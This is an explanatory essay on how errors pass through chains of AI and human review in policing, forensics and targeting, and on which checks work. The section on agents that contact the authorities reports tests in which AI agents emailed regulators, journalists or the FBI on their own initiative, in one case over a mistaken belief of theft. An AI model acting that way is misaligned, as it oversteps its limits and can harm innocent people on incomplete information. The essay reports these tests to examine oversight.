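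A question like "Is this Cole?" has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong will always agree. The value of a second check on such a question depends on how often the second model is wrong when the first one is, which the 60% figure doesn't measure. The models in these tests also answered separately. In a chain, the second model usually sees the first's answer and may copy it, as in an information cascade, which could make the check even weaker.

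Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA, which takes account of how accurate the models are:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. Two models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions would agree about 81% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 90% of the time, CAPA is about 0.46. Zero means they agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means they always agree. (The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

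Goel and colleagues found that CAPA, a measure of how much models' mistakes overlap, rose with accuracy among 130 models. They also had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

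This problem seems to persist in newer models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so voting missed an available correct answer on about 14% of them. The 87% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 60%, because the questions and models were different. Better models also make fewer mistakes in total, and a checker that is rarely wrong can be very useful even if it makes the same mistakes as other models.

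### Police reports drafted by AI

American police already use a short version of the chain. In 2024 Axon, a major supplier of police body cameras, launched Draft One, which transcribes the camera's audio and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a draft report with gaps. The officer fills in the gaps, edits the draft and signs it.

A 2025 EFF investigation found that Draft One didn't keep the original draft. An Axon manager had said this was deliberate, to avoid "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Without the draft, nobody can easily tell whether an officer wrote a mistake or missed one the software made. A California law in force since January 2026 requires police to disclose their use of AI in a report and to keep the first draft for as long as the final version. Comparing the two would also show how much officers change, which is some evidence of how carefully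 they read the drafts.

In Heber City, Utah, police were testing software that drafts reports, and one draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog. The Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. Any reader would catch that mistake, but an officer could more easily miss a wrong name that the software had picked up from a police radio.

A draft can also repeat an officer's own mistake. A program working from Jager's body camera audio in Reno would have picked up his claim of a "100% match", but it couldn't have checked Killinger's driving licence or compared the two faces.

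Prosecutors use police reports to decide whether to charge someone, and may know little else about the case at that stage. In 2024, the prosecutor's office for King County, which includes Seattle, told police it wouldn't accept reports written with AI. It mentioned an otherwise excellent report that referred to an officer who hadn't been at the scene. Refusing all AI-written reports avoids these mistakes but also gives up any improvement on officers' own memories, which can be wrong too. Disclosing the use of AI is a milder approach, and it was enough to get the attention of the Arizona judge who released a drunk-driving suspect.

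### Agents that contact the authorities

Banks must report suspicious transactions to the US Treasury. Oracle and other companies sell banks AI agents that gather a customer's records and draft a written account for an investigator. Unless the investigator opens the records herself, she is in much the same position as the detective in Cole's case.

The best-known examples of agents contacting the authorities on their own come from tests. In 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to email in a made-up company and told it to act boldly. When the model found evidence of serious fraud, it sometimes wrote to regulators or journalists. Anthropic warned that this could go wrong if an agent had incomplete or misleading information.

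Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, ran a simulation in which a Claude model managed a vending machine business. The model decided to close the business and wrongly assumed that it had done so. When the simulation kept charging the usual fee of two dollars a day, the model took this for theft and tried to email the FBI to report a cybercrime. The email never reached the real FBI, and one odd run is little evidence of how often a working agent would do this, but a real agent could make the same kind of mistake.

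At a real company, an AI agent might send the police a well-written report with dates and amounts. The police would need to know that an agent had sent it and whether a person had checked its claims.

### What agents could check

Agents could also catch errors that people miss. The detective in Cole's case may have time to read only the recommendation, but an agent could reopen the face search in every case and, in Cole's, report that 19 other people scored almost as high. It could compare every old entry in a target database with a recent picture. Agents can work through far more files than a police force or an army has staff to read.

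The 22.7% fall in factual errors that Kim, Gu and colleagues found is the best support for adding checks between agents. They suggest that errors fell because agents compared each other's reasoning before accepting it. The benefit was largest in financial analysis, where numbers are easy to verify. But the arrangement with a coordinator took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent.

The evidence that agents will reopen the original data is weaker. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that research agents often wrote conclusions that their own cited sources didn't support, and suggested that reading those sources more thoroughly could help. An agent that can open every file may still work from a summary unless somebody requires it to read the original. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warned that superficial monitoring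 could make an unreliable system look more trustworthy.

Complete logs have helped catch at least one error. *Beyond Memory* (2026) describes a case in which an agent counted hedged answers as positive evidence and so inflated a result in a shared research wiki. A later audit caught the mistake because the system had recorded where each experiment's figures came from. The record didn't prevent the mistake, and someone still had to check it.

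Many current logs would need more detail. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, calls the tracking of where agents' memories come from "underdeveloped". It recommends recording which agent introduced a claim, which one verified it and which one reused it. In Cole's case, such a log would show that one agent introduced his name, two reused it and none verified it.

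## Checks that stop an error, and what they cost

A log can show that nobody verified Cole's name, but someone still has to verify it. That person needs to form her own view, know where the name came from and be able to reach everyone who has already received it. Her organisation also needs to know how often she is wrong. There are ways to do all of this, some supported by good evidence, but they take staff time, and most also let some guilty people go or delay help for someone who needs it.

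### Judging before seeing the flag

In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A government review found that the examiners' reasoning was partly circular, because they read details into the smudged mark after seeing them in Mayfield's print. *Biased and Biasing* notes that the FBI laboratory then put more emphasis on working in a fixed order, at least partly because of this finding.

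In linear sequential unmasking, a forensic examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and writes down what she sees before anyone shows her a suspect's print. An early version let her change her notes freely afterwards, provided she recorded the changes. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) proposed tighter rules, under which she would also record how confident she was. If she later wanted to change something she had been sure of, a colleague might have to examine the mark without knowing her opinion.

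A face search could work the same way. The analyst would first describe the picture of the thief and decide whether it was good enough to search. She would then compare the candidates in random order and record her decision before seeing their scores. The scores have to be shown eventually, because the detective needs them to see how close the other candidates came.

Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested what such a procedure would guard against. They had 149 members of the public compare a suspect's face with three innocent candidates. In one task, they randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. People rated the face with the top score as the most similar but were no more likely to pick it as the culprit. In another task, they randomly assigned each candidate a biographical detail.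 The man described as having a record of similar crimes received 51% of the identifications, about twice as many as either of the others. Hiding criminal records may therefore matter more than hiding scores, though the two tasks also used different faces.

Most of these volunteers picked somebody, 74% in the first task and 57% in the second, although the right answer was always "none of them". Stewart and Kukucka suggest that candidate lists include faces of people who couldn't have committed the crime, such as lookalikes who died before it. If an analyst picks one of these faces, the choice is certainly wrong. An ordinary candidate list would rarely reveal such a mistake.

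The evidence on changing only the order of information is less encouraging. Oberlader and Verschuere (2024), in *Bias is persistent*, asked 308 lay people to assess criminal risk from a case description. Irrelevant details biased them, and presenting the information in order of relevance didn't reduce the bias. In a later reply to critics, *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, they said they had tested only one part of the method, and still called the full method promising. Withholding irrelevant information seems safer than showing it late.

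Researchers who study AI advice often ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made a prediction, rated their confidence, saw what one or more AI systems predicted and then decided. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains how to score the results. Someone over-relies on the AI if she gives up a correct answer for its wrong one, and relies too much on herself if she keeps a wrong answer after seeing its correct one. If she and the AI agreed from the start, nobody can tell whether she relied on it. Researchers use the first answer mainly to measure reliance, so these studies don't prove that committing to an answer first makes people more accurate. But a police force that recorded first answers could at least count how often its staff abandon correct ones.

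Slowing people down can also make them too sceptical. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) found that showing people the AI's intermediate steps helped on hard tasks where its advice was misleading, but those who didn't judge the steps well sometimes went on to reject good advice.

### Blind second opinions

Many laboratories have a second examiner verify a match, often after telling her the first examiner's conclusion. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes an examiner who wrongly declared a match in a proficiency test. A colleague who knew his answer checked it and agreed "without any further discussion". The paper calls such verification worse than ineffective if it suggests that two people reached the conclusion independently.

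In the one study of verification in firearms cases, the odds of disagreement were five times as high when the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. For example, if informed examiners disagreed in 4% of cases, blind ones would disagree in about 17%. The difference was larger when the first examiner had higher professional status than the second. Some of the extra disagreements were presumably mistakes by the second examiner, but blind verification at least gives the laboratory a chance to investigate them.

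The Houston Forensic Science Center has tried blind verification in routine casework. According to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, the two examiners initially reached different conclusions in eight of 40 firearms cases and resolved all eight by discussion. The figures don't show who changed their conclusion, so some examiners may have deferred to a senior colleague.

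Blind reviewers can still make the same mistake. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* estimated that a second examiner working independently would contradict 81% of missed identifications and repeat the other 19%. The examiners missed 8.8% of true matches overall, so if their errors had nothing in common, a second examiner would repeat only about 9%. In terms of the earlier formula, this puts *d* at about 0.11, even though nobody copied anyone. (These were missed matches. False ones may behave differently.)

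A blind second opinion roughly doubles the examiners' work, and it loses some correct flags.

### Detroit's procedure

Detroit's police have some of the most detailed rules on face searches of any American force. The rules come from the city's June 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom its officers wrongly arrested after a face search. The city paid him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) contains the full settlement, which the court can enforce for four years.

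| Step | Main rules |
| --- | --- |
| Request | Only for robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion |
| Search | The examiner must reject a picture of unsuitable quality |
| Lead | A second examiner and a supervisor must also sign |
| Lineup | Police need independent evidence against the suspect first; the witness must have seen the culprit in person; the officer showing the photographs doesn't know who the suspect is |
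| Arrest | Police need reliable evidence beyond the match and the lineup, and two commanders must approve in writing |
| Warrant request | The lead report must go with it |

The rule about evidence before a lineup is probably the most valuable. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* attributes every wrongful arrest involving the technology in Detroit to lineups based solely on a face match. Having a different officer show the photographs prevents hints, but a witness can pick a lookalike such as Dillon without one. Detroit also bars using the search result's photograph in the lineup, though another picture of the same man will look much like it. The photographs must also be shown one at a time, which may add little. *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?* found no significant difference in accuracy between showing them singly and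 all together.

The procedure could still become a formality in two places. A second examiner must confirm the lead, but the policy doesn't require her to be unaware of the first examiner's choice. The lead report also has boxes for the further evidence. Some are for DNA, fingerprints and phone records, which a lookalike would be unlikely to match. Others are labeled only "Witness Statements" and "Other", and a hurried detective could tick "Witness Statements" based on something a witness said at the lineup.

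Detroit's rules also let some criminals go free. The theft of watches that led to Williams's arrest would no longer qualify for a facial recognition search. If police had a clear video of a robbery and a victim who saw the robber's face, but nothing else to go on, they couldn't show the victim a lineup, let alone make an arrest. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens.

The settlement also ordered the police to audit their past cases within 180 days, or by about the end of 2024. Auditors had to find every arrest or warrant that followed a face recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023, and record what independent evidence had supported it. If there was no such evidence, the department had to tell the prosecutor, who might then inform the defence, as the ACLU (2024) points out. The results would be an unusually good measure of how often a large police force arrested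 people on a match alone, but the settlement doesn't require the department to publish them, and they don't appear to be public. A lack of new lawsuits would be only weak evidence that the new rules work, because earlier wrongful arrests took years to come to light.

### A record that travels with the flag

Detroit's lead report gives the detective and the judge more information than Dillon's investigator seems to have received. It includes the original picture, any edits to it, and anything that makes it unreliable, such as poor light. It also gives the date of the matching photograph and the number of other photographs of the same person in the database. That number is useful because if the database holds five pictures of a man and the search returned only the oldest, he may have looked like the thief only ten years ago. The form has a box for how many candidates the search produced, but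 apparently none for their scores.

Every page of the report carries the warning that a match is not an identification. The warning is accurate, but it appears on correct and incorrect matches alike, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. A judge needs facts about the particular case. The table shows what an entry could contain for Reed, the innocent man in the earlier phone shop story, and for a hypothetical building on a target list.

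| | Warrant application | Target file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | Reed may be the man in the shop's video | Building 14 is a barracks |
| Evidence independent of the flag | None | None |
| Evidence against | Reed says he was abroad | A business listing shows a clinic |
| Source and date | Face search, 3 March; still attached, face partly turned away | Satellite image from 2015, attached |
| Score and alternatives | 91; the next four scored 90, 90, 89 and 88 | Analyst's judgement; no other use considered |
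| Evidence that derives from the flag | Detective's comparison; shop assistant's choice in a lineup | Reviews in 2019 and 2022, which reread the 2015 entry |
| Not checked | Passport records, phone location | Any image since 2015 |
| Sent to | Detective, prosecutor | Planning staff, two headquarters |
| Expires | 60 days after the search | One year after the latest image |

The row on independent evidence comes near the top because it should decide most cases. A judge who reads "None" there can refuse the warrant without knowing anything about face recognition. The row on what nobody checked gives her an obvious question to ask, and makes it harder for an officer to say later that he never thought of those checks.

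Filling in such a form might take 20 minutes. New York's police found 2,510 possible matches in 2019, so the forms would have taken about 840 hours, less than half of one person's working year. A bigger risk is that officers will paste in the same answers each time or have a language model fill in the form. A supervisor could test for this by picking a few entries and asking to see the passport records the officer claimed to have checked.

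### Taking a flag back

A correction often fails to reach the people who are about to act, as with the cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County, the analyst's note about the school in Minab and the withdrawn warrant in Herring. Giving up the technology also doesn't undo its past results. *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* (Blake, 2026) reports that Milwaukee's police have stopped using face recognition, but cases that involved it are still in the courts.

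An organisation can recall a flag only if it knows who has it. The software could give each flag a number, and anyone who used the flag in a document would have to enter that number and list the recipients. When somebody withdrew the flag, a program would look up every document with the number, then every document citing those, and repeat the search until it found no more. For Reed's match, it would find the analyst's email, the lineup form, the warrant and the entry on patrol car computers 200 miles away. It would notify everyone holding one of these, suspend the warrant until a judge had decided whether the remaining evidence was enough, and prompt someone to telephone anyone who hadn't confirmed receipt.

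The audit trail breaks if anyone passes the flag on without its number, as a detective might by emailing "the suspect is Reed" or mentioning him on the phone. Detroit's rules partly deal with this by requiring staff who share a result by phone or in person to record who received it, when and how. But the department has to keep its audit trail for only one year. Kimberlee Williams's arrest took almost five years to become public, so a log kept for Detroit's minimum period could have been deleted almost four years before then.

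Keeping the log for longer creates a permanent list of people whom the police once wrongly suspected. An organisation could reduce this harm by deleting the names and keeping only each flag's number and recipients.

A simpler safeguard is to check the original record just before acting. An officer's computer could check the issuing court's record to see whether Reed's warrant was still active, instead of relying on a copy. This requires a working connection and an accurate original, so it would not have protected the school in Minab, where the original was wrong.

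Expiry dates help when nobody has noticed the error. An entry past its date would stay on the list, but planners couldn't use it until someone had confirmed it with new evidence, such as an image newer than the last one. Without that requirement, staff could renew an entry just by rereading it. Rechecking 10,000 entries a year at an hour each would keep five or six people busy full time. Some entries for real military sites would also become unusable because nobody had rechecked them in time. Giving runways a longer period than ordinary buildings would reduce both problems.

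### How many flags to audit

To find out how many errors get through, an organisation can take a random sample of the flags it accepted and investigate each one again. For an error rate of about 10%, the number needed to estimate it within 3 percentage points is

1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 384.2

so 385 flags. The 1.96 sets the confidence level, meaning that about 95% of such samples would give an estimate within 3 points of the true rate. A margin of 5 points needs only 139 flags, while a margin of 1 point needs 3,458. A small police force needs fewer. If it accepts only 400 flags a year, a sample of 197 gives the same 3-point margin, because it covers about half of them.

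The arithmetic works only if the auditor can find out whether each flag was correct. If she rereads the same file, she will probably approve whatever the reviewers approved, and the measured error rate will be too low. She needs evidence that the chain didn't use, such as travel records. Checking 385 flags at four hours each would take one person most of a year. A smaller sample of rejected flags is also worth investigating, to estimate how many correct ones the reviewers rejected.

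Planted cases are easier to score because somebody already knows the answer. Houston's laboratory disguises test cases as ordinary police submissions, down to the packaging, according to *Blind testing in firearms*. The police normally enter cartridge cases into a national ballistics database before sending them to the laboratory, but the test cases have to skip that step. A police force that planted false matches would need a similar precaution to keep volunteers' names out of real warrants. Except in toxicology, preparing Houston's samples costs little each year compared with buying standard tests, though the initial supplies were expensive.

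A few planted cases give little information about any one reviewer. If she catches 16 of 20 wrong flags, her true rate could be from about 56% to 94%. The results become more useful when an organisation combines them across a team or over several years. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted cases and take more care with them than with real ones.

Rejection rates are the easiest figures to collect. The careful reviewer in the earlier example rejects 5% of correct flags and 80% of wrong ones. If 10% of the flags she sees are wrong, she should reject 12.5% of all flags. She would have about a 1 in 800 chance of approving 50 in a row, so a colleague with the same caseload who approves 50 in a row probably isn't examining them. She would have a 7% chance of approving 20 in a row, so a run of that length is weak grounds for an accusation.

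A near-zero rejection rate can also mean that few of the flags are wrong. If an earlier reviewer has removed almost every error, leaving only one wrong flag in 500, even an excellent reviewer will reject very few. Planting errors among the flags can help distinguish her from a reviewer who approves everything, because she will catch most of them.

Managers shouldn't turn the rejection rate into a target. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) compared workers whose reliance on AI was visible to a human resources evaluator with workers whose reliance wasn't. The first group relied on it less, and the difference was equivalent to overruling at random 14% of the AI recommendations that the second group had accepted. Reviewers who know their manager counts rejections could similarly start rejecting correct flags to look independent.

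### Europe's two-person rule

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that require a second reviewer. Article 14(5) bars organisations from acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition cameras in a street, until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*.

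The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. These are the settings where a false match is most likely to lead to arrest or detention. An exemption makes some sense when an officer has seconds to decide whether to stop a passer-by, but much less when a detective has a week to prepare a warrant request. The rule also covers only remote biometric identification, so it wouldn't apply to a fraud score like MiDAS's or to a gun alert.

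The rule was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union adopted amendments that July postponing it to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers new units of the same model. Public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030, but a private company could apparently keep using an older model indefinitely.

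The second person adds little if she copies the first, so the value of this check depends largely on what "separately" means. The Act's explanatory notes, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, allow the system's operator to be one of the two, and suggest that an automatic log of both verifications may be enough. Two people who each click to confirm, a few seconds apart, might therefore meet the requirement.

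Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, the log must record when someone used the system, which database it searched, which images produced a match and who verified the result. An auditor could use that to find a pair of reviewers who never disagree. The log doesn't have to record who received the match afterwards, so it wouldn't be enough to recall a false match.

### Whether review only adds another signature

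Critics of mandatory review say it mostly produces paperwork and makes bad decisions look respectable. Detroit's experience partly supports this. The city's police told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that after Robert Williams's arrest they had written a face recognition policy with "three independent sign offs". They later arrested Porcha Woodruff anyway. Her case led the department to require evidence besides the match, which the sign-offs evidently hadn't provided.

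Suppose that six people sign each flag in turn, about as many as in Detroit's current procedure, and that all but the first copy the previous decision 80% of the time. Using the earlier figures for 1,000 flags, of which 100 are wrong:

| Arrangement | Right flags left | Wrong flags left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six people who mostly copy | 813 | 8.4 |
| Two people who judge blind | 812 | 4 |

Two blind reviewers reject as many correct flags as the six approvers in this example, but let through half as many wrong ones. Detroit's approvers may well do better than these six, because some of them have to look for new evidence as well as examine the match.

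People can correct a machine's errors even when they see its answer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a program that helps reviewers decide whether a court should rule against someone who never answered a lawsuit. The reviewers accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and its correct advice helped more than its mistakes hurt. On most of the legal requirements, they did better than either the program or people working without it. Such reviewers can check each recommendation against the case documents, so they have more evidence than an officer who has only two photographs.

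The objection is therefore right about reviewers who see only the previous person's conclusion, but mostly wrong about reviewers who have their own evidence. Before adding a reviewer, an organisation could ask what she might find that would make her refuse to approve the action. A commander who reads only the detective's summary would struggle to find anything, but a clerk with access to travel records could have cleared Reed in an afternoon.

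Emergencies leave less time for such checks. Police can't wait for travel records when a camera may have detected a gun outside a school. They can still go at once, with the picture on a screen in the car and someone on the line who can call them off.
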